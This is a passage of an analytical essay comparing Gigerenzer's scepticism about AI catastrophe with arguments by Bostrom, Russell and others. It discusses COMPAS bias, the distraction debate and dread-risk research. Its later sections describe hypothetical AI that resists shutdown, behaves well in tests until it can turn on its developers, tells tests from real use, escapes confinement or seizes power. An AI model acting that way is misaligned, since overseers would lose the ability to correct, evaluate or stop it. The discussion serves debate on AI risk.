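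Transparency would not make the predictions fair either. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, both COMPAS and the online participants wrongly flagged close to 40% of Black defendants and fewer than 30% of white ones. The participants were not told anyone's race. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 30 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It will wrongly flag 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend in the first group (40%) but only 12 of the 70 in the second (17%). Publishing the formula would let everyone see and debate this gap but would not remove it.

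### The distraction claim

Gigerenzer connects these harms to superintelligence most directly in the LMU interview, where he says that stories of an all-powerful AI are often designed to generate attention and fear and to distract people from actual problems. He says the real danger comes from "the ultrarich billionaires who control it".

Gigerenzer is right that a few very rich people have alarming power over AI. But this is an odd reason to worry less about superintelligence. If these people cannot be trusted with a chatbot, they should not be trusted with something far more capable, even if they could control it.

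The utopian story diverts attention from present harms by making every failure look temporary. In the book extract, Gigerenzer sums up its message as a promise that AI will tell people what to do once it gets a bit smarter, and he remarks that nobody ever suggests people should become smarter too. If COMPAS is wrong about a third of defendants, people who believe the story can call for a better COMPAS without asking whether judges should be using it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which Müller and Spielkamp wrote for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, gives an environmental example. Some enthusiasts argue that AI will help to develop fusion power, which will solve the damage done by energy use. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if fusion comes too late.

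Gigerenzer's claim that these stories are "designed" to "distract" from present harms combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Either can be true without the other. For example, a sincere warning can still crowd out other concerns.

### Do warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

The best evidence on the effect comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by two political scientists in Zurich (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what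 AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they didn't lower the ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. People thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by a writer who takes the catastrophic risks seriously, cites the study as a refutation of the distraction claim.

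One result suggests that stories of doom do distract from present harms. In the second experiment, the doom headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, but it is a reason not to consider the question settled.

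The study is good evidence against a simple version of Gigerenzer's claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about surveillance or bias. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read five headlines once. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas parliamentary committees and foundations have to divide limited time and money among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the study's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

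Critics have evidence that worries about catastrophe have reached lawmakers and funders. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellow from one of its programmes who worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show influence, but they would show distraction only if the money and time would otherwise have gone to privacy or discrimination, which is far from obvious. The European Union's AI Act is a partial counterexample. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024, after a year of headlines about extinction, and it bans some kinds of social scoring and some software that predicts who will commit crimes. It might have been stricter without those headlines. To test whether worries about catastrophe distract from present harms, someone would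 have to trace hearings, grants and staff time over several years and see whether work on present harms shrank as work on catastrophe grew.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Another AlgorithmWatch author, Kayser-Bril (2026), makes the case about motive most sharply. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead talk about enormous future harm, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only they can control what they have made. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call to pause the training of powerful AI, but none of these executives paused it. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen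 repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules.

Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret plan is unlikely and thinks the executives simply noticed that the story worked. That is plausible. Musk, for example, founded his own AI company in the year he called for a pause. But he had already described AI as "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), long before there was an AI Act to weaken. Talk of catastrophe has also led to proposals that companies disliked. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction warning, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

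Many who give these warnings also have little to gain from protecting the industry. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the call for a pause and the extinction warning, is a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. He then led the writing of "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats that scenario as part of an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and corporate power. Bengio, Hinton and Kokotajlo may be mistaken about superintelligence, and they have their own reputations and research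 funding to consider, but it is hard to see why they would want to distract anyone from what the companies are doing.

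## How does his work on dread risks bear on warnings of AI catastrophe?

A sincere warning can frighten people out of proportion to the danger. Gigerenzer has studied such fears for more than twenty years, mainly through dread risks, unlikely events that kill many people at once and so provoke more fear than risks that kill as many over time. "It's not about dying, it's about dying together," he said in Stats + Stories' *Reading, Writing and Risk Literacy*. In *Nummer sicher*, he told Geyer that over ten years terrorists killed an average of three people a year in Germany, while drivers distracted by their phones killed more than 300. Yet many Germans tell pollsters that terrorism is the greatest danger, and cheerfully admit to texting at the wheel.

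### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

His best-known study of dread risk is about Americans who stopped flying after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. If some of them drove instead, road deaths should have risen, because driving is much more dangerous than flying. Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

Gigerenzer first tested this in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), which covered the last three months of 2001. He found 353 more road deaths than the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*.

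He extended the analysis to a full year in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Air travel fell by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December, compared with a year earlier. Before the attacks, driving had been growing by 0.9% a year, and in the three months after them it grew by 2.8%. On rural interstate highways, where people drive long distances, growth rose from 1% to 5.2%. These increases faded after about a year.

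Fatal crashes followed the same course. Their number had been very stable, ranging from about 2,500 in a typical February to 3,500 in a typical August, but it was above the five-year average in each of the twelve months from October 2001. After subtracting the small rise from earlier in 2001, Gigerenzer found 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers he counts on the four hijacked planes. He chose the passengers for comparison because the drivers wanted to avoid their fate. The extra road deaths come to about half of the roughly 3,000 people killed in the attacks as a whole.

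Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths in the first three months after the attacks. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, give one reason. American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so growth of just under 3% in late 2001 was not unusual. Su and colleagues did find more deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents involving drink or drugs. They suggested that people living near the attacks drove worse because they were under stress. If so, fear still caused deaths, but by impairing people's driving rather than by leading them to drive instead of fly.

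Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. As Ayton and colleagues report, monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. It rose most in states with many highway miles or cars per person, and traffic deaths rose where driving did. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also calculated that Su's test of driving would have missed an effect of the size being tested for about three times in four. But they conceded that new security checks had made flying a nuisance, which would have led some people to drive even if they weren't afraid to fly.

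Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated an even higher toll of 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in total. The attacks probably did increase road deaths, but it is less certain how many of the dead would otherwise have flown.

Fear doesn't always have this effect. After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards avoided trains but did not drive more, and López-Rousseau's *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no extra road deaths. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling. Cycling casualties in the second half of the year were 214 above the forecast, but car casualties did not rise. Avoiding a dread risk causes more deaths when the alternative is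 more dangerous and people can easily switch to it.

### Is AI catastrophe a dread risk?

Gigerenzer does not appear to have called AI catastrophe a dread risk, so the link is an inference from other things he has said. In his 2022 book, he warns against a "technophobic panic" that returns with every major invention. Doctors once warned that train passengers would suffocate, and when radio spread, people worried that children needed rest rather than jazz. He also says that stories of an all-powerful AI are often designed to create fear. He made a similar point to Geyer about terrorism, saying that many governments use it as a reason to introduce surveillance.

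Gigerenzer's work on dread risks could help explain why people fear AI catastrophe, since human extinction would be the extreme case of many people dying at once and is more newsworthy than a faulty parole score. It doesn't show that the fear is excessive, because his argument about flying relied on known death rates for planes and cars, and nobody has a death rate for AI catastrophe.

Suppose that such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. If the chance of it happening in the next ten years is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, far fewer than the roughly 12 million people who will die on the world's roads in that time if the current rate continues. If the chance is 1%, the expected number is 80 million, almost seven times the number of road deaths. The two numbers are equal if the chance is about 1 in 670. So whether people fear AI too much or too little depends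 on a probability that they can't estimate from past cases.

Gigerenzer would probably refuse to put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe, and he would be right to if the alternative is to multiply 8 billion by a guess and present the result as a finding. But without a number, he can't use the argument that worked for flying. He could say that Americans were too afraid of planes because he could show how safe planes were, and he can't show this for superintelligence.

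The psychological evidence doesn't clearly show that such fear is exaggerated either. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) cites a finding that fear peaks at risks that kill around 100 people and is no greater for risks that kill more. If that is right, people may fear extinction no more than they fear a plane crash, which would be far too little if the two were equally likely.

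Bodemer and colleagues, who worked at Gigerenzer's own institute, also question whether it is a mistake to fear dread risks more than slower risks that kill as many people. They simulated populations that lost the same number of people either at once or over ten years. The sudden loss usually left fewer people alive over the following decades, especially when it hit children and young adults, who then had no children of their own. Part of the difference arises simply because victims of the slower risk live longer before it kills them. Still, they conclude that people's stronger fear of sudden disasters is "ecologically rational", a term Gigerenzer himself uses to express approval. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to rebuild the population.

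### COVID-19 and the turkey

Gigerenzer has written about a danger with no reliable death rate before, in a 12 March 2020 op-ed on COVID-19, *Why What Does Not Kill Us Makes Us Panic*. In a passage that the investment firm Marcellus quotes, he grouped the new disease with swine flu and avian flu as dread risks, which people fear while ignoring the common flu. He also wrote that nobody could calculate the risks with confidence, and that people would know only in hindsight whether they had overreacted or underreacted.

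By November Gigerenzer was calling COVID-19 a real case of a dread risk. In *Das Spiel mit der Gefahr*, Tomic (2020) asked him how seriously people should take the restrictions if they had to live with uncertainty anyway. "Very seriously," Gigerenzer answered (in German), adding that people shouldn't ignore a risk because they can't estimate it precisely. He recommended weighing the evidence and taking precautions. This seems a much better standard for judging AI warnings than the story about trains and jazz. The COVID-19 case also shows that a danger can fit the pattern of a dread risk and still deserve the fear.

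His comparisons with ordinary dangers have a related weakness. In *Fear Of Dread Risks* (2016), he points out that lightning kills more Americans than terrorism does in a typical year. That is true, but typical years leave out most of a risk that consists mainly of rare disasters. The September 11 attacks in 2001 killed as many Americans in one morning as lightning does in more than half a century.

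In *Risk Savvy*, Gigerenzer calls the general mistake the "turkey illusion". On the first day of its life a turkey fears that the farmer will kill it, but he feeds it instead, and again on the days that follow. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from experience, puts the chance of another feeding after *n* feedings at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 2/3 after the first day and about 99% after the hundredth. The farmer kills the turkey on the day before Thanksgiving, when its confidence is highest. Gigerenzer used the story to criticize banks that had calculated their risks from the calm years before the financial crisis of 2008.

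The same objection applies to his remark about trains and radio, which suggests that because past panics about technology came to nothing, this one probably will too. His examples also leave out technologies that did turn out to be dangerous, such as asbestos. In the LMU interview, he recalled living in constant fear of nuclear war in the 1970s. Few people would call that fear silly just because the war never came.

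The turkey example does not show that AI is dangerous, however, because a pet parrot can have the same record of feedings and be in no danger. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing why each bird is fed. For AI, that means examining the reasons people give for expecting a catastrophe.

### The case for expecting a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence is possible because nothing suggests that the human brain is close to the limit of what a physical system can do, and there are several technical routes to something better. He adds that once machines are good enough at AI research, they can help build their successors, and progress may become very fast.

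Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that machines with many different final goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would still have a reason to stop people from turning it off, and a use for the materials people need to live.

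Finally, Bostrom argues that people might not be able to correct their mistake. A superintelligence could escape any physical or digital confinement, so its developers would have to give it the right goals beforehand. They also could not rely on its good behaviour in tests, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". Like the turkey, the developers would grow more confident with each successful test.

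Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary engineering. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. But people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and the better the machine is at its job, the more damage a badly written objective can do. Such a machine also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it could then no longer achieve its objective. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

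These arguments better support claims about what could happen than about what will happen. The orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, not that developers are likely to produce one that does. Instrumental convergence matters most for a machine that single-mindedly pursues a goal over a long time, and many useful AI systems may never do that. If progress is gradual, people may also see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and learn from it.

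Gigerenzer could also object that taking over the world is about as unlike chess as a task can be. It has never been done, there are no data on it, and everything depends on how billions of frightened people and their governments react. If the stable-world principle holds anywhere, it should hold here, so a machine could be brilliant at mathematics and still fail badly at conquest. This would be a better argument than any he has made about AI catastrophe, but it would not be decisive. People have seized power in very uncertain conditions without being able to predict much, and an AI would only need to do better than its opponents. A failed attempt could also kill a great many people.

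The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, is more cautious than Bostrom. It finds that current systems lack the capabilities to permanently escape human control, though they are improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. Experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. The report also finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it is not itself a treacherous turn.

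Some proponents give numbers anyway. The Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. In January 2026 Russell gave a 25% chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI would arrive before the investment bubble burst, and called this a gut feeling. Gigerenzer has spent much of his career defending gut feelings, but he told LMU that intuition works best when a person has a lot of experience in an area. By that standard, Hubinger's and Russell's numbers deserve limited trust, as does Gigerenzer's own confidence that superintelligence won't come, because nobody has experience of it.

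### Where they disagree, and where they don't

| | Gigerenzer | AI-risk proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible? | Not through deep learning, though other routes to intelligent machines may exist | Yes, though they disagree about how and when |
| Does serious harm require it? | No, poor algorithms already do harm | Not for misuse, but a permanent loss of control would require AI far more capable than today's |
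| Who or what is the danger? | The people who own AI, and users who stop thinking for themselves | AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the people who race to build it |
| What should people do? | Learn how algorithms work, demand transparency and limit the companies' power | Require evidence of safety before anyone builds such systems |

The first row matters most, but the gap between Gigerenzer and Russell is narrower than Gigerenzer's talk of fiction suggests. In January 2026, Russell also doubted that language models alone would lead to AGI, even after developers combined them with methods for searching through many possible lines of reasoning. Like Gigerenzer, he thought new ideas were needed. But Russell also asks what happens if researchers succeed. Gigerenzer has no obvious answer, although the research he recommends might lead to AGI.

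In the second row, they are mostly talking about different harms. We can't infer how much harm strong algorithms could do from the harm that weak ones do.

The two positions in the third row, blaming machines and blaming people, are compatible. In Bostrom's and Russell's arguments, the machine has dangerous goals because people built it before they knew how to build it safely. Competition between rich owners is one reason that might happen. Bengio has warned that advanced AI could concentrate enormous power in a few hands, which is very close to Gigerenzer's complaint about billionaires. The main disagreement is over whether the owners would stay in control, as Gigerenzer assumes.

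According to a review of his book by CAIS, a German institute for internet research, Gigerenzer proposes individual and collective "stop rules" to limit the power of technology companies. The reviewer objects that he underestimates how fast AI learns and has no political strategy for getting the rules enforced. The second objection also applies to many people who warn of AI catastrophe, such as Russell and Bengio, who cannot make the companies agree to their proposals. Russell wants companies to prove that a system is safe before they may build AGI, and suggests "red lines" that no AI may cross, such as copying itself without permission or helping terrorists make biological weapons. In October 2026 Bengio urged employees who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies.

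Both sides want outsiders to check what companies say about their products, but they would not always want the same checks. The openness Gigerenzer wants is feasible for a bail rule with a handful of points. Publishing the billions of numbers inside a large neural network would explain very little to a defendant, and would let anyone run the model without its safeguards. Russell complains that the world tries hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands but spreads AI as fast and as widely as possible. For the most capable systems, giving independent inspectors full access while keeping the model secret could reconcile the two aims. That would fall short of what Gigerenzer asks for, but the companies would no longer be the only ones who know what their systems can do.
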